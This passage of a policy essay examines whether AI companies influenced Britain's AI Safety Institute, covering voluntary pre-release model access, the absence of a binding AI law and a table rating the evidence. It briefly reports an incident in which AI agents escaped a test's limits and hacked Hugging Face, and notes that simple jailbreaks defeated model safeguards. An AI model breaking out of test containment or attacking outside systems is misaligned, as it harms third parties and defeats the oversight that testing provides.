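Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. By its first anniversary, the British institute had run several joint tests with the American one. In its review of that year, the British institute acknowledged that such work "require[s] contributions from the AI developers".

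The arrangement was still voluntary in September 2026. In a letter published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister about an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering legal requirements, and how confident it was that developers were testing their models properly before release.

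The exact terms on which each developer gives the Institute access in 2026 are not established. The Institute may get much better access in practice than it did in 2024, but that would not give it a right to access.

### Why a tester that needs permission is dependent

A developer could influence government testers who had never worked for an AI company, owned no shares in one and knew nobody in the industry, because it controls access to its models before release. If it offered them five days with a new model and they thought they needed four weeks, they could accept the five days or refuse and learn nothing before the release. They could also complain publicly, but the developer might then offer them less time with its next model.

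A former OpenAI employee on the team would face the same choice. She might accept too easily because she trusts her old colleagues, or she might know that other testers had been given longer and ask for the same. Replacing her would not give the team more power to insist on more time.

This dependence has limits, because a developer that refuses to let a government test its model may embarrass itself, and ministers can threaten to legislate. More governments have also begun asking to test models. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), on the law blog Opinio Juris, counts seven institutes set up in other countries in the two years after Britain's. A developer will find it harder to refuse one of these institutes if they work together, but can choose the least demanding one if they compete.

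A legal right of access to models would do more than a change of staff to reduce testers' dependence on the companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow law on frontier AI safety that would build on the companies' existing promises. It would leave details such as model access to expert authorities and keep the AI Safety Institute from becoming a regulator. Under such a law, testers would not need a company's goodwill to get access.

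### Who chose voluntary access

Sunak seems to have obtained the first promises himself. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025, passage reproduced by DiscountMags), he got the heads of the three developers to agree to let the government test their latest models before release. When they visited Downing Street in May 2023, Hogarth was not yet chair and the advisory board did not exist.

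Of the three people with clear industry ties, only Clifford could easily have influenced this request. He was already advising ministers on the Taskforce and had arranged a meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman. No public evidence shows that he suggested asking for voluntary access or advised against demanding more. He helped negotiate the wider agreement at Bletchley, but by then the government had chosen to rely on the companies' consent.

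Other governments made much the same choice without Hogarth or Clifford. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written about six months after the summit, noted that most governments, apart from China's and the EU, had so far chosen not to create binding rules for advanced AI. Several had set up safety institutes instead. Some of them may have copied Britain, so their choices are not entirely independent evidence. But they suggest that a British government with different advisers would probably also have relied on companies' promises rather than binding rules.

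The companies' influence over the government's access to their models is much easier to see than the effect of any personnel or advisory tie. The government wanted that access, no law required the companies to provide it, and their leaders could discuss it directly with the Prime Minister.

### The absence of a binding law

The White Paper of March 2023 already favoured working through existing regulators. It said ministers expected to pass one small law "when parliamentary time allows", which would require those regulators to take account of the government's principles for AI. The King's Speech that November, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include an AI bill.

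Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Donelan in December how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation. She answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just one aspect of AI. She also argued that a law takes about a year to pass, whereas the next models would arrive within six months, and that no country fully understood the risks yet. These are fair reasons to start testing before legislating, but less convincing reasons to drop a small duty that her own department had proposed.

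The developers' aims are hard to establish. Morrison wrote in June 2023 that all the major AI laboratories were pushing for some regulation, but that it was unclear how much they wanted or who should bear the burden. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Most of their interviewees feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The leading developers could probably accept having no British AI law, and some may have preferred it.

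There is little sign that people with ties to AI companies were the reason Britain had no AI law. Ministers had chosen their approach before they appointed Hogarth, and it suited their aim of attracting technology companies to Britain. Clifford defended the White Paper to MPs after the summit, but there is no public record of him or Hogarth advising against a bill. The lack of a law also continued under later Prime Ministers. Birhane and colleagues mention that a planned British AI bill has been delayed, and Onwurah was still asking about legal requirements in 2026, under the third Prime Minister since the Taskforce began. The comparison between Prime Ministers is imperfect because Clifford also advised the second.

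The Taskforce may have benefited AI developers by helping to delay a law, regardless of where its staff came from. When MPs asked about legislation, Donelan repeatedly cited the Taskforce's experts and the voluntary agreement on testing. "There is sometimes a tendency to presume that legislation is the only answer", she told them. When developers agree to voluntary tests, ministers can cite the agreement as a reason to wait, and the developers can still change their minds later.

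When Donelan cited the companies' voluntary promises as evidence that they took public concerns seriously, Clark replied, "they would say that, wouldn't they?" He also asked how her department could cope when the largest companies had far more people working to influence it than it had to answer them. Its dedicated AI teams had about 120 people at the time. Donelan said she had also brought in people from civil society and smaller businesses, and that ministers were careful about how they divided their time.

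### Evidence that the Taskforce was not serving the companies

In April 2023, two months before his appointment, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build extremely powerful AI without knowing how to make it safe, and that governments should step in. Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic, so the essay seemed to go against his financial interest. It also makes it harder to believe that ministers chose him to please the industry, because his criticism of the race was already public.

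He still held this view in September, when he told peers that there was "a race occurring between companies and countries". But his opinions are weaker evidence than actions would be, and the Taskforce had no power to slow anyone down. A critic could add that warnings about extremely powerful AI make the companies building it sound impressive.

Hogarth's stated aim of stopping companies "marking their own homework" is only modest evidence of the Taskforce's independence. He gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested itself before publishing a document explaining why it was safe enough to release. He called this an earnest effort, but thought that leaving such judgements to the companies was "not a tenable situation". A company that wanted to remain the only judge of its products would not have welcomed an outside tester, but one that was confident in its models might have, because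 customers are more likely to believe a government. Donelan told MPs that the companies' leaders were themselves uneasy about marking their own homework.

The results published in May 2024 are better evidence. The Institute had tested several models for dangerous knowledge, hacking skills, the ability to act on their own and the strength of their safeguards. Just before the AI summit in Seoul, it reported that even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) could defeat the safeguards. A tester friendly to the companies could easily have kept quiet about this at that time.

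The Institute did not name the models in its progress report, which spared any one company embarrassment. More importantly, the models were already available to the public, so the Institute did not need a developer's cooperation to test them. Its willingness to criticise them is therefore weaker evidence of how blunt it would be about an unreleased model. The same report gave no results for the model the Institute had tested before release.

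### How strong the evidence is for each decision

A "weak" rating means the evidence is about as easy to explain without the influence in question. "Moderate" means the evidence suggests influence, but a good rival explanation remains. "Strong" means the decision is hard to explain without that influence.

| Decision | Evidence that companies influenced it by any route | Evidence that a person with a tie made the difference | Best rival explanation for the effect of ties |
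|---|---|---|---|
| Change of name and focus to "frontier AI" | Moderate | Weak | Sunak had already chosen AI safety as the summit's subject |
| Security risks first | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Security officials had the same concerns |
| Voluntary access to models | Strong | Weak | Sunak dealt with the company heads himself |
| No binding law | Weak to moderate | Weak | Ministers already preferred light regulation |

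Several government records could change these ratings. Emails and drafts from the summer of 2023 would be the most useful for rating influence on the Taskforce's name. If they show that a company employee, or an adviser with a tie to a company, proposed "frontier", the evidence of influence would be stronger, though the name would still matter less than what the Taskforce chose to work on.

Knowing who briefed Hogarth, and when, would help a great deal in judging whether the companies influenced the order of risks. If GCHQ raised the threats first, there would be little reason to credit the companies. If developers' staff raised them first, and Hogarth adopted their list over other officials' objections, the rating for ties would rise to strong. Minutes of the advisory board could also show whether Christiano or Clifford argued for particular tests.

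The government could make it easier to judge whether Clifford's ties affected model access by publishing any notes of the May 2023 meeting and any advice he gave beforehand. A note in which he told Sunak not to ask for legal powers would be strong evidence that they did. The access agreements, with a list of requests that developers refused, would show how much the testers depended on the developers.

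The papers that officials sent to ministers before the 2023 King's Speech should show who advised dropping the promised legal duty on regulators, and whether the companies' offer of voluntary testing was one of the reasons.
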